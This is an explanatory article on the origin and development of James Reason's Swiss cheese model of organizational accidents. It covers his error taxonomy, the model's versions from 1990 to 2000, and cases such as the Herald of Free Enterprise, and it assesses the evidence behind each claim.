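# James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents: origin and development

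## What does the Swiss cheese model say, and what was it built to explain?

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in systems with several layers of protection, such as airliners, nuclear power stations and hospitals. James Reason (1938–2025), a British psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it between the late 1980s and 2000, and it became one of the most popular models in safety work.

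The Swiss cheese model describes a hazardous system as having several barriers between its dangers and the people they could hurt. Every barrier has weaknesses, so Reason compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops whatever came through. An accident can happen only when the holes line up and leave a clear path from the hazard to a victim. Some holes come from errors and rule-breaking by people at the front line. Others come from decisions that designers, managers and others made earlier, sometimes many years earlier. Reason (2000) gave much the same description in *Human error*, a British Medical Journal article that shares its title with his 1990 book. He added that the holes keep opening, closing and moving about, which a drawing of cheese cannot show.

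A kitchen fire illustrates the model's vocabulary. A cook leaves a pan of oil on the stove to answer the phone, and the oil catches fire. The kitchen's protections against such a fire are the cook's attention, a smoke alarm, and a fire blanket by the door. Each is a *defense*, meaning anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm, whether a device, a person's check, a procedure or a rule. *Defense in depth* means having several defenses in succession, so that no single failure leads to harm.

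Walking away from the pan is an *active failure*, an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system. Its effect is immediate and usually short-lived; if the tenant had come back after a minute, the gap would have closed again. The alarm stays silent for an older reason. The landlord had fixed it to the ceiling above the toaster, it went off at every breakfast, and some earlier tenant took the battery out. The alarm's bad position and its empty battery compartment are *latent conditions*: weaknesses that earlier design, management or maintenance decisions created and that can lie dormant for years. (Reason's earlier writings use "latent error" or "latent failure" for the same thing.)

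Reason built the Swiss cheese model to explain *organizational accidents*. These happen in well-defended systems when several defenses fail together, and their causes reach back into how the organization is run. They are rare and severe, and include explosions, crashes, collapses and releases of toxic material. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, Reason contrasts them with individual accidents, the frequent, mild falls, bangs and knocks that keep a worker off work for a few days.

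### From the teapot to a classification of unsafe acts

Before he studied disasters, James Reason began in medicine, switched to psychology, and took his doctorate in 1967 on motion sickness, according to Flight Safety Australia's *This man may have saved your life* (2025). In the early 1970s, he was making tea at home when his cat began howling for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot.

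Reason was then a lecturer at the University of Leicester and short of research topics, according to *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of his memoir *A Life in Error*. The slip interested him because it made a kind of sense. He could make tea and feed the cat without thinking, the cat had caught his attention just as he was about to move the spoon, and an open teapot, like a cat's bowl, can hold food.

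Reason began to write down his own errors, then involved his wife and students. At Manchester he had staff and students keep diaries of actions that had not gone as planned. Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026) recall in the British Academy memoir *James Reason* that he had no shortage of entries. The diaries fed into *Absent Minded?* (1982), which he wrote with Klara Mycielska. He later reported that about 40 percent of absent-minded slips were "strong habit intrusions", in which part of another well-practiced routine takes over. That figure covers only slips that people noticed, and Reason says that many errors pass unnoticed, so the diaries are better evidence for what kinds of slip exist than for how common each kind is.

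Reason defined an error as an occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to reach its goal and the failure is not due to chance. If falling space debris strikes down a pedestrian crossing the street, the pedestrian has not reached the other side but has made no error. Reason classified errors by where the failure occurs, and the medical examples of the first three kinds below are his own.

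- **Slip.** The plan is right and the action goes wrong. A physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams of a drug and writes 5.
- **Lapse.** The plan is right and memory fails. A nurse gives a dose of medication late.
- **Mistake.** The action goes as planned and the plan is wrong. A junior doctor prescribes the usual dose of an antibiotic to a patient with kidney disease, without knowing that such patients need a different one.
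- **Violation.** The person departs from a rule on purpose. A nurse who knows that a colleague must check an injection gives it unchecked because the ward is busy.

Reason called any of these an *unsafe act* when someone commits it in the presence of a hazard. He divided mistakes further, using a scheme by the Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen. In a rule-based mistake, a person meets a familiar-looking problem and applies the wrong ready-made solution, as when a family doctor sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis. In a knowledge-based mistake, such as the junior doctor's, the person has no ready-made solution.

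The distinctions matter because slips, lapses, mistakes and violations have different causes. People make slips and lapses while doing routine work they know well, so telling them to learn the job better is little use. Mistakes are harder to detect because everything appears to be going to plan. Violations often begin as corner-cutting, which clumsy procedures encourage, as Reason explains in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour*, the next chapter of the 2008 book.

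### Why the psychology of error fell short

In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge. The bridge sheared off the top deck and six people died. The driver, who normally drove a single-decker on that route, told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Psychologically, a strong habit had intruded in familiar surroundings. Reason concluded in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that the severity of an error's outcome depends largely on the circumstances, not on the mental process behind the error. Somebody who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster is only mildly embarrassed, but an operator at Chernobyl made the same sort of slip with a reactor control.

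A theory of slips could explain why the driver forgot, but not why a double-decker was on that route or what, besides the driver's memory, was supposed to keep it away from the bridge.

Violations posed a different problem. In a research program on road safety, Reason wrote most of the items for a questionnaire that asked drivers about their slips, errors and violations. Violations predicted accidents better than errors and lapses did, which somewhat disappointed him, according to Pidgeon and colleagues, one of whom worked on the study. Chernobyl also involved violations. As Darby reports Reason's account, a slip at the start of a test left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators could not raise it to the level they wanted and deliberately carried on, in serious breach of the safety procedures, partly because they did not fully understand the reactor's physics and partly because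 they were determined to finish the test. Studying attention and memory does little to explain that determination. Reason wrote that violations forced him to consider motives, social setting and institutions.

Then came the inquiries. Reason had planned *Human Error* as a book for cognitive psychologists, and he added its chapter on disasters after official investigations into a run of catastrophes in the 1980s:

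| Disaster | Date |
|---|---|
| Toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India | December 1984 |
| Loss of the space shuttle Challenger | January 1986 |
| Explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine | April 1986 |
| Capsize of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge, Belgium | March 1987 |
| Fire at King's Cross underground station, London | November 1987 |

Some sources misdate these accidents. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a detailed history of the model, puts the Herald accident in 1988, and Darby found that *A Life in Error* in one place dates Chernobyl to 1985. Reason also did not always list the same accidents. The opening of the added chapter, *Latent errors and systems disasters*, leaves out King's Cross and includes earlier cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. All five accidents in the table appear in his Royal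 Society journal paper *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990).

The two inquiry reports that impressed Reason most, on the Herald (1987) and King's Cross (1988), reversed investigators' usual practice of concentrating on whoever was at the controls. The Herald sailed with its bow doors open because of an oversight by the crew, who were overworked, short-handed and under pressure from management to keep to a tight docking schedule at Dover. Reason concluded that front-line staff tend to inherit an accident already in preparation, and in *Human Error* he described their part as "adding the final garnish to a lethal brew".

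### What Reason took from others

Sociologists had proposed similar ideas before Reason. Barry Turner studied a large number of British accident inquiry reports from 1965 to 1975 and published a theory of disasters in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that large accidents have a long incubation period, during which anomalies and communication failures build up within and between organizations until people's assumptions about safety no longer fit the system they work in. The final error then occurs in a system that is already degraded.

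The 1977 runway collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, shows what this adds. In their 1982 book, Reason and Mycielska had stressed how ordinary the errors behind it were, above all the KLM pilot's belief that he had clearance to take off. Turner's approach leads to other questions. Aircraft diverted by a bomb threat elsewhere had filled the airport, so an investigator would ask whether the controllers could cope with so many non-standard movements on the ground and whether anyone had planned for such a day.

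In January 1987 Reason gave a routine seminar on cognitive errors at Exeter, where Turner taught. Afterward, in a hotel bar, Turner and his colleagues urged him to include organizations in his explanation of disasters. Reason first did so properly in a short article on Chernobyl later that year. This account comes from Pidgeon and colleagues, and Nick Pidgeon had collaborated with Turner, so it reflects how Turner's side remembers the events. Larouzee and Le Coze say only that Reason may have turned Turner's incubation period into his own "resident pathogen", a medical metaphor for a latent condition. The Royal Society paper does not cite Turner.

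It does cite the American sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways that nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that a disturbance in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. He concluded that society should do without some of these technologies altogether. Reason kept Perrow's description of these systems but not his conclusions. If the preconditions of a disaster are mundane human and organizational failings that build up over time, people can in principle find and repair them before the disaster happens. This is the model's practical promise, but a follower of Perrow would doubt this part of the model most, because weaknesses are hard to find in advance when nobody can foresee how a system's parts will interact.

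The distinction between active and latent failures has more than one source. When Reason introduces it in the Royal Society paper and in *Human Error*, he cites Rasmussen and O. M. Pedersen, who had described the anatomy of an accident in an early 1980s paper on risk analysis for nuclear plants. Elsewhere he wrote that the distinction owed a great deal to Mr Justice Sheen, whose inquiry into the Herald had traced the underlying faults beyond the ship's officers and crew to people higher up in the company. Reason did not treat the organizational insight as new. He combined it with a detailed psychology of unsafe acts and, with the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, drew a diagram of the result.

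### The price of defense in depth

In 1990, Reason wrote that layered safety measures had made many high-risk technologies largely proof against any single failure, human or mechanical. He called this an enormous engineering achievement, but said that elaborate defenses also make a system opaque to the people who control it. Cheap computing had supplied many of the defenses, and it had also distanced operators from the process they were nominally running. Much of the time, they did little more than check that the readings stayed within limits.

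Layering can also hide trouble by letting a gap in one defense go unnoticed. If a cook's attention is the only defense, a lapse soon produces smoke. With an alarm and a blanket as well, any one of the three can be missing on an ordinary evening and nothing happens, so the tenant has no way of telling from experience that the alarm is dead. A chemical plant or a railway can collect many such gaps. Reason thought that this slow accumulation, mostly in organization and management, had become a greater danger than the breakdown of a major component or an isolated operator error, and that more engineering fixes would not solve it.

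He argued for the claim about opacity without measuring how much operators could see. Chernobyl fits the claim only in part. The operators there did not understand the state the reactor was in when they improvised and disabled its remaining defenses, but a reactor with fewer safety systems might have confused them just as much. The claim is most convincing for defenses that do nothing until an emergency, such as alarms, relief valves and backup pumps. Normal operation doesn't show whether these still work, so an organization that adds one also has to check it.

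## How did Reason's 1990 model explain an accident?

Reason and John Wreathall drew the first version of the model on a napkin in a pub one evening in 1987. They had met at a conference on human error in the early 1980s, and Wreathall was staying with Reason, who was struggling with the manuscript of *Human Error*. Reason had come to think that explaining what goes wrong in an organization requires first saying what should go right. In a 2015 message that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, Reason recalled that Wreathall began to draw overlapping planes and that he himself added the holes.

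That memory dates from nearly thirty years after the event, but it fits what Reason wrote at the time. In the acknowledgments of his 1990 Royal Society paper, he says that the framework came out of discussions with Wreathall. Wreathall, an engineer, supplied a plan of a working organization and the nuclear industry's practice of defense in depth. Reason added an account of how each part fails and how the failures combine.

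This was Mark I of the model, which nobody had yet compared to Swiss cheese. The first four of its five planes are parts of ordinary production, and only the last is a defense.

### The five planes

Reason began with production because every technology he had in mind produces something, whether energy, a chemical or the transport of people. He believed that any such system has five basic elements, each of which can fail in its own way.

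| Plane | What it does when healthy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | Designers and senior executives set goals for production and safety, and share out money, equipment, people and time | Fallible decisions |
| Line management | Departments such as operations, training, maintenance and finance carry out the strategy | Too few staff, poor schedules, inadequate procedures, weak training, shoddy repairs |
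| Preconditions | Equipment is reliable and of the right kind; workers are skilled, alert, knowledgeable and motivated | Psychological precursors of unsafe acts, such as overload, time pressure or ignorance of the system |
| Productive activities | People and machines do the right thing at the right time and place | Unsafe acts |
| Defenses | Safeguards prevent foreseeable injury, damage and costly outages | Missing or inadequate safeguards |

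Reason assumed that latent failures originate mainly in the errors of senior decision makers. "Assumed" is his own word, and the paper has no evidence that compares one level with another. In the model, these errors cause different problems at each level below. For example, a decision to save money might leave the operations department short of staff, and an overtired worker might then forget a valve. Reason acknowledged that people at every level also have weaknesses of their own, since anyone can become stressed or fail to notice a hazard.

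Reason wrote that even the best-run organizations make a significant number of influential decisions that turn out to be mistaken. He therefore did not take bad decisions as a sign of bad executives, and he saw the practical task as detecting and repairing the consequences.

The healthy form of the preconditions plane includes good equipment, but the plane's failures are all psychological. Reason places dangerous equipment one plane earlier, as a failure of the people who bought it.

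### Why production tends to win

Every organization has to divide limited resources between production and safety. The two goals are compatible in the long term, but in the short term spending more on one can leave less for the other. Reason thought that organizations would usually favor production when the two conflicted, partly because its returns are more certain. A ferry company that buys a faster loading ramp can work out how many minutes it will save. If the company hires another deck officer instead, it can't tell which accident, if any, the officer will prevent, because chance plays such a large part in accidents.

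Feedback on the two goals also differs. Production figures arrive quickly and are easy to read, and good ones encourage more of the same. Feedback on safety is mostly bad, irregular and often misleading, and it may get attention only after a major accident or a string of incidents.

Executives who look at the safety record can still misread it. They may blame a bad record on careless operators, then reassure themselves by listing the safety devices and procedures already in place. Reason called these reactions understandable, but thought they hide the real remedies and lead to more bad decisions. His reasoning is psychologically plausible, but he gave no figures on how companies divide their budgets.

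### One failure type, many unsafe acts

Reason borrowed a distinction between *types* and *tokens* to describe how a failure changes form between planes. A type is a general kind, and a token is one instance of it. For example, the word "error" contains three tokens of the letter r. He credited Patrick Hudson of the University of Leiden with first applying the distinction to accidents.

Deficient training is a failure type. In the workers it affects, it can appear as overload, time pressure, a wrong idea of the hazards, ignorance of the system or poor motivation. Each of these tokens then acts as a type for the next plane. Somebody working under time pressure may skip a check, misread a dial or leave a tool inside a machine, depending on the task, the surroundings and luck.

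Reason used "tokenism" for safety work that tries to stop one particular unsafe act from happening again. He considered it futile in most cases, because the possible acts are almost infinite in number and most of them are unforeseeable. A few, such as not wearing protective equipment, are recognizable enough for a targeted campaign. For the rest, he recommended removing the psychological precursors or, better still, the management failures behind them, since correcting one of these failures could in principle eliminate a large class of unsafe acts.

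The same condition can also have different causes. Time pressure, for example, can come from poor scheduling, inadequate procedures, inappropriate training or failures of maintenance. This makes the scheme flexible, but it also lets an investigator trace almost any unsafe act to almost any department.

### How a trajectory gets through

Some unsafe acts will happen whatever managers do, so the last plane consists of defenses against them. Reason included psychological defenses as well as physical ones. The psychological defenses were procedures that help people notice and correct their own errors, and he thought industry had made little use of them.

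Reason called the chance that one isolated act will get through every layer of a well-protected system "vanishingly small". He gave no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows why the planes behind the defenses matter. Suppose three safeguards each fail on one occasion in a hundred. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together on one occasion in a million. But if the same neglected maintenance contract covers all three, the figure could be far closer to one in a hundred, because they may well fail together.

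In Reason's model, an accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity", a path through gaps in the system's defenses. Latent failures in the organization and the defenses open part of this path. Local triggers open the rest, and these are often unsafe acts committed while the system is in an unusual state. His examples of such states include the exceptionally cold night before the Challenger launch and the electrical tests at Chernobyl just before the reactor's annual shutdown. Operators sometimes open the last gaps themselves, for reasons that seem sensible at the time. At Chernobyl, for example, the test plan required them to switch off the emergency core cooling system.

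### The Herald of Free Enterprise

The Herald left Zeebrugge for Dover on March 6, 1987, with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the vehicle deck and the ship capsized within minutes. Mr Justice Sheen's report, published that September, confirmed 188 deaths. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the number as 193.

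Reason mentioned the Herald disaster several times in the Royal Society paper but never analysed it by the planes of his model. His definitions make it possible to sort Sheen's findings by plane.

The decision makers were the company's directors. Sheen found that they had not properly considered what orders their ships needed for safety. Managers ashore had turned down captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut.

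At the level of line management, the company sent its ships to Zeebrugge with one deck officer fewer than on the Calais route, and it pressed crews to sail early. Its orders also required the officer in charge of loading to be in two places at once, because he had to make sure the doors were closed and also be on the bridge before the ship left.

The preconditions followed from this. The officers were in a hurry. The captain took silence to mean that the ship was ready, because standing orders required his officers to report problems but not to confirm that all was well. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin.

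Several unsafe acts came next. The assistant bosun did not close the doors. The bosun, the last man on the vehicle deck, left them open because he did not think closing them was his job. The chief officer went up to the bridge without seeing them shut, and the captain put to sea without asking whether they were.

Almost no defenses remained. Nobody on the bridge could see the doors, and no light showed their position. The vehicle deck had no bulkheads to stop incoming water from running to one side. The ship's low bow, caused by an unusually high tide and an unsuitable berth, was also a local trigger.

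Reason himself classed the low bow as a local trigger and the open doors as the result of active failures, and behind those failures he put the crew's working conditions and the pressure to keep to schedule. The rest of the classification is inferred from his definitions, including where it places the directors' neglect, the conflicting orders, the captain's assumption that silence meant all was well, and the missing light. Oddly, his list of disasters in which failures of line management played a significant part includes Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and King's Cross, but not the Herald.

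Other ways of sorting are possible. For example, the missing light is a gap in the defenses, but refusing to install it was a decision, so someone else might reasonably put it on either plane or both.

At least one latent failure was visible in advance, since captains had asked for the light before 1987. In 1983 a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, had sailed from Dover with its doors open after its own assistant bosun fell asleep. Disciplining him would have dealt with a token, a single instance of the failure, while a light on every bridge would have dealt with something closer to the type. Sheen's inquiry could not establish how many similar requests other companies turn down every year without losing a ship.

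### The resident pathogens

The resident pathogens of Reason's metaphor sit in a human body and cause disease only in combination with something else, such as stress or a toxin. He had cancer and heart disease in mind, which do not have single causes. Reason drew five assumptions from the comparison:

- The more latent failures a system contains, the more likely an accident becomes.
- Complex, tightly coupled and opaque systems contain more of them. Simpler systems need fewer to produce an accident, because they have fewer defenses.
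- The higher a person's position in the organization, the greater that person's opportunity to create them.
- Nobody can foresee all the local triggers, but people with enough access and knowledge can assess the latent failures beforehand.
- Safety specialists would therefore achieve more by finding and removing latent failures than by trying to prevent active ones.

The claim about numbers is hard to check because the paper does not define what counts as one latent failure. A company's refusal to fit lights on three ships, for example, could count as one failure or three. Under the claims about complexity, a complex plant has more latent failures than a simple workshop, but an accident there also requires more of them to coincide, so these claims do not show which of the two will have more accidents.

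The practical conclusion also depends on what it costs to find and fix latent failures. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) begins with a parable in which "enlightened people" tell managers that management created the conditions for an operator's mistake. The managers ask how anyone can know that the fixes will be worth the fortunes they would cost, and the enlightened people hesitate to answer.

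### The test Reason set

Reason wrote that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were still unacceptably vague. He also thought it was uncomfortably similar to accident proneness, the largely discredited theory that some people are naturally more likely to have accidents than others. That theory lost support when researchers found that the people with the most accidents were a "club" whose membership kept changing. Researchers also found very little evidence of an accident-prone personality.

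He thought that his own metaphor would go the same way if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. To avoid this, researchers would have to find a general set of indicators of a system's health, comparable to a white cell count or a blood pressure reading. They would then have to show that the indicators were clearly connected to accident liability in many kinds of system and accident.

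Most organizations did not collect the information needed for such a test. They counted accidents and injuries, but those counts came too late to prevent the harm. Some could also audit unsafe acts, but the results usually went no higher than supervisors. Reason most wanted channels for reporting latent failures to executives, but these were rare. Shell was already funding a project to develop suitable indicators, which led to a tool called Tripod-Delta.

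Reason suggested watching how executives respond to bad news, using a scheme by Ron Westrum. Some organizations deny the problem and may dismiss whoever reported it. Others make a local repair, such as disciplining an operator or modifying one piece of equipment. The most effective organizations treat the problem as general and reform the system.

The closest thing to a test result in the paper is a finding Reason took from a 1983 work by Urban Kjellén. Among companies matched on other variables, top management's concern with safety best distinguished the safe from the unsafe, followed by an effective safety information system. An outsider could try to measure both in advance. But telling apart companies whose records are already known is easier than predicting which ones will have accidents, and a good record may itself make managers look concerned.

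### The nuclear industry's figures

Reason also cited figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. In 1985 it analyzed 180 reports of significant events that it had received in 1983 and 1984. It identified 387 root causes and assigned 52% to human performance, 33% to design, 7% to manufacturing and 3% to external causes. The other 5% were unknown.

Reason concluded that at least 92% of the root causes were man-made, adding together human performance (52%), design (33%) and manufacturing (7%). The figure is true but not very informative, because people design, build and run every part of a power station. Counted this way, every cause is man-made unless it is external or unknown.

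His other conclusion matters more. He wrote that operators had initiated only about 8% of the root causes, and that most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and the organization. The institute had divided the human performance problems further, and multiplying each share by 52% gives its share of all root causes:

| Human performance problem | Share of these problems | Share of all root causes |
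|---|---|---|
| Deficient procedures or documentation | 43% | 22.4% |
| Lack of knowledge or training | 18% | 9.4% |
| Failure to follow procedures | 16% | 8.3% |
| Deficient planning or scheduling | 10% | 5.2% |
| Miscommunication | 6% | 3.1% |
| Deficient supervision | 3% | 1.6% |
| Policy problems | 2% | 1.0% |
| Other | 2% | 1.0% |

Reason did not explain where the 8% came from. It matches the row for failure to follow procedures, so he probably treated that row as the operators' share. If lack of knowledge and miscommunication are also attributed to operators, their share rises to about 21%. Their share could also be below 8%, because maintenance workers fail to follow procedures too.

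In these reports, the analysts blamed the written procedures more often than they blamed people for departing from them. The figures therefore count against the belief that operators' carelessness explains most trouble in nuclear plants. Two other studies that Reason cites also found that maintenance errors played a major role, and simple omissions were the largest group of human problems.

How causes are classified still depends on who does the classifying. Woods and colleagues argue that attributing an error to a person, a team or an organization is a social and psychological process rather than an objective, technical one. When a worker skips a confusing step, one analyst may record a deficient procedure and another may record a failure to follow it. Larouzee and Le Coze report that Reason himself observed that almost any accident analysis will turn up latent conditions, and that deeper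 investigations concentrate on them more.

The 387 causes also average just over two per report, which is weak support for a theory in which many factors have to coincide, although most of these events were presumably far from disasters. The institute's analysts started from events that had already happened, so their figures can't show whether plants with no significant event in those two years had manuals that were just as bad.

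## How did the model change between 1990 and 2000?

Reason redrew the model several times in the decade after *Human Error*, mostly while he was working with companies and regulators that wanted to use it. Shell paid for some of the research, and he also worked with British Airways, Qantas and Australian air accident investigators. Larouzee and Le Coze, who compared the drawings, think he was probably adapting the model to what he learned from this work.

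| Version | What the drawing contains | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Mark I, 1990 | Four planes of production and one of defenses | (starting point) |
| Mark II, early to mid-1990s | Organization, workplace and person, then three layers of defense | A direct path from the organization to the defenses |
| Vertical version, 1995 | Levels of an organization, from top to bottom | Feedback between the levels |
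| Mark III, 1997 | Hazards, defenses and losses, with a triangle of causes underneath | Every slice is a defense |
| BMJ version, 2000 | Slices of cheese and an arrow | No causes |

The versions overlap in time. Larouzee and Le Coze reproduce a Mark II drawing from a 1989 publication, so Reason was already revising Mark I before *Human Error* came out.

### Mark II and the path around the operator

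Mark II reduced the four planes of production to three: the organization, the workplace and the person. The workplace plane covered problems that Mark I had divided between line management and psychological preconditions, such as poor schedules and time pressure. The single plane of defenses became three layers.

The more important change was a second route to an accident. In Mark I, every trajectory had to cross the plane of unsafe acts on its way to the defenses. Taken literally, this meant that an accident could not happen unless an operator had done something wrong, because a plane without a hole would have stopped the trajectory. Accident reports persuaded Reason that accidents do happen without unsafe acts. Mark II therefore has an arrow running straight from the organization to the defenses, and he later described front-line unsafe acts as "not essential – though common" in making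 gaps.

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins gives the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as examples of accidents without active failures. Neither crew did anything to cause the loss of its shuttle, and both accidents resulted from decisions that managers had made before launch. But the examples depend on who counts as an operator. If the managers who approved Challenger's launch were in direct contact with the system, their decision was an active failure.

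Mark II also accounts more easily for the missing warning light on the Herald of Free Enterprise. The managers' refusal to fit one left a gap in the defenses directly, without first making anyone tired, hurried or careless. The shortage of deck officers contributed indirectly, through its effects on working conditions and the crew.

### Tripod-Delta

While revising the drawing, Reason was also working on Shell's project to develop indicators of a system's health. Willem Wagenaar, a psychologist at Leiden University, joined the project first and then invited Reason. Jop Groeneweg did the fieldwork for his 1992 doctoral thesis. In his slides *The Human Factor* (2014), Patrick Hudson, another member of the team, recalls that the project started at the beginning of 1987 and that major accidents were always its main concern, with personal safety second.

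Wagenaar contributed the idea of the "impossible accident", whose causes are so numerous and so scattered among different people that nobody involved could have foreseen how they would combine. Reason contributed the idea of resident pathogens. Together, the two ideas suggest looking for the individual causes before an accident, since nobody can predict how they will combine.

The team sorted these ingredients into *general failure types*, eventually eleven, including design, hardware, maintenance, procedures, training, communication and incompatible goals. Tripod-Delta measures them with a checklist. People at a site answer yes-or-no questions about specific things they would have noticed, such as whether a job recently stopped because a tool was missing. The answers produce a profile of the site, and managers work on the failure types with the worst results. A companion tool, Tripod Beta,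 traces the latent failures behind an incident that has already happened.

Reason's 1990 test requires that sites with bad profiles go on to have more accidents than sites with good ones. *Winning hearts and minds*, an article on a consultancy's website, reports that accidents fell by 30% in six months after four drilling rigs in the Netherlands used Tripod-Delta, but this result does not compare sites with bad and good profiles.

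This figure comes without accident counts or a comparison with other rigs, and on four rigs the counts may have been small. If the rigs normally had ten accidents in six months, chance alone would bring the number down to seven or fewer in about one six-month period in five. Even a real fall would show only that the rigs became safer after their managers had paid attention to safety, not that the scores could be used to tell a dangerous rig from a safe one.

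### The versions of 1995 and 1997

In 1995 Reason published a vertical version of the model in an aviation book he wrote with Daniel Maurino, Neil Johnston and Rob Lee. One path leads to the accident through human error and another through the failure of barriers. Double-headed arrows represent feedback, and the accident is a loss of control over the risks. The drawing also separates an organization's culture, which depends on senior managers' decisions and changes slowly, from the climate of a particular workplace, which can change quickly.

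Reason soon dropped this version, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later publication that used it. This version came closest to showing influence in both directions, which critics later said the model lacked.

Mark III appeared two years later on the cover of *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, a book for safety practitioners. Its upper part shows only hazards, defenses and losses. The slices between the hazards and the losses have no labels, and all of them are defenses. Reason had stopped drawing production and protection separately because many parts of a system do both jobs. A train driver, for example, moves the passengers and stops at red signals.

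Mark III changed the meaning of a hole. In Mark I, a hole could be a bad budget or a tired mechanic, but in Mark III it is always a gap in a defense, made by either an active failure or a latent condition. The budget and the mechanic's tiredness now belong in a triangle below the slices, with unsafe acts at the tip, workplace factors in the middle and organizational factors along the base. The direct path from Mark II remains as a route that bypasses the unsafe acts.

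Causes run up the triangle, from the organization to the workplace to the unsafe act, and investigators trace them back down. In the kitchen fire, an investigator would go from the silent alarm to the missing battery, the toaster and finally the landlord. The triangle doesn't show where to stop, so the investigator could go on to ask why the building rules allowed an alarm above a toaster.

### From latent failure to latent condition

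In his 1997 book, Reason also replaced "latent failure" with "latent condition", because a decision can leave a weakness in a system without being an error. Larouzee and Le Coze, drawing on an interview with John Wreathall, report that Reason made the change on Wreathall's advice.

In 1990, Reason already did not treat bad decisions as a sign of bad executives. Later, he no longer assumed that the decisions themselves had to be bad. His example was the allocation of resources. No organization can give every department all it wants, so some get less than others, and the shortage may cause trouble years later even if the money was divided sensibly.

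Reason also compared latent conditions to oxygen, which a fire needs, while a source of ignition causes it. This comparison is less helpful because every kitchen contains oxygen, so anyone explaining a particular fire will point to the burning pan. By the same logic, the unsafe act would be the cause of an accident and latent conditions would only be background, which is nearly the opposite of what he wanted safety specialists to conclude. Shortages are a better example because they differ between organizations and managers can do something about them.

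The new term, "latent conditions", is fairer to managers, but it makes the evidence from accidents harder to interpret. If every organization has latent conditions, even those with excellent records, then finding several after a disaster doesn't show that the organization was worse than others.

### The argument Reason put to doctors

In the British Medical Journal of March 18, 2000, Reason contrasts two ways of thinking about error. Followers of the *person approach* blame the individual's forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and respond with measures such as poster campaigns, extra procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of a lawsuit. Followers of the *system approach* assume that people will make errors even in the best organizations, and try to change the conditions they work in. After an accident, they care more about how and why the defenses failed than about who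 blundered.

Reason thought that the person approach still dominated medicine, and he understood its appeal. Blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and it suits managers who want to protect the institution. In Britain it was also legally convenient. But blaming individuals ignores that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved. If a hospital dismisses a nurse for confusing two similar ampoules but keeps using both, another nurse could make the same mistake.

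Finding such traps requires staff to report their mistakes, and people who expect punishment keep quiet. Reason cited a judgment that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless, and he considered that work similar to medical practice in many respects. The figure depends on who is judging and what they count as blameless, and it may be different for hospitals.

Reason still thought some actions deserved blame. In a *just culture*, staff agree on which actions do and which don't. British Airways had to decide this in the early 1990s, when it was developing a confidential reporting system. According to Pidgeon and colleagues, the airline did not blame employees who reported errors promptly and in good faith, and reserved sanctions for the very few serious and intentional violations.

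The article then describes the model, in which the holes in the cheese open, shut and move. Reason names two harmful effects of latent conditions, which correspond to the two paths of Mark II. Some latent conditions provoke errors, such as understaffing, fatigue and inadequate equipment on a hospital ward. Others create lasting holes in the defenses, such as unreliable alarms or unworkable procedures.

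Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes. People can swat them one at a time, but more keep coming, so it is better to build stronger defenses and drain the swamps where they breed. The swamps are the latent conditions. The analogy repeats his earlier argument against "tokenism" in a form that doctors could remember more easily.

Reason also argued more confidently in 2000. He stated as fact that people can identify and remedy latent conditions before an accident happens, without citing a study that had tested this. In 1990 he had listed it among his assumptions and explained what it would take to test it. He also wrote in 2000 that nearly all adverse events combine active failures with latent conditions. This implies that accidents without active failures are rare, although such accidents had led him to redraw the model.

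### Lessons from aircraft carriers

Reason ended the article by discussing organizations that have fewer accidents than one would expect from their work. Social scientists, mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, had studied these *high reliability organizations* for about 15 years. They had looked at nuclear power plants, air traffic control centers and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers.

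The high reliability organizations valued variation in how people behave as well as the uniformity most managers seek, because people keep a system safe by adjusting to events as they happen. On a routine day, orders came down the hierarchy, but in an emergency, control passed to the experts on the spot. Staff expected errors, trained to recognize and recover from them, and kept rehearsing familiar failures while trying to imagine new ones. When something went wrong, they looked for ways to reform the whole system.

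The researchers had picked these organizations for their good records. Finding out whether the habits produced those records would require checking how common the same habits are in organizations with bad records. Even the civilian organizations employed many former service members, and Reason traced some of the flexibility to this military tradition, which hospitals would find hard to copy.

At a symposium in Australia the same year, Reason said more about people as a source of safety, Flight Safety Australia reports. His examples included the "Gimli Glider", a Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel over Canada. The first officer remembered a military runway from his air force days, and the captain glided the plane there and landed without any deaths. Reason also cited research on surgeons. All of them made errors, but the best compensated well because they had expected errors and mentally rehearsed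 how to recover.

The Swiss cheese drawing can show a surgeon as a slice and a surgeon's mistake as a hole, but nothing in it represents a surgeon who notices a hole and closes it.

### What the simple drawing left out

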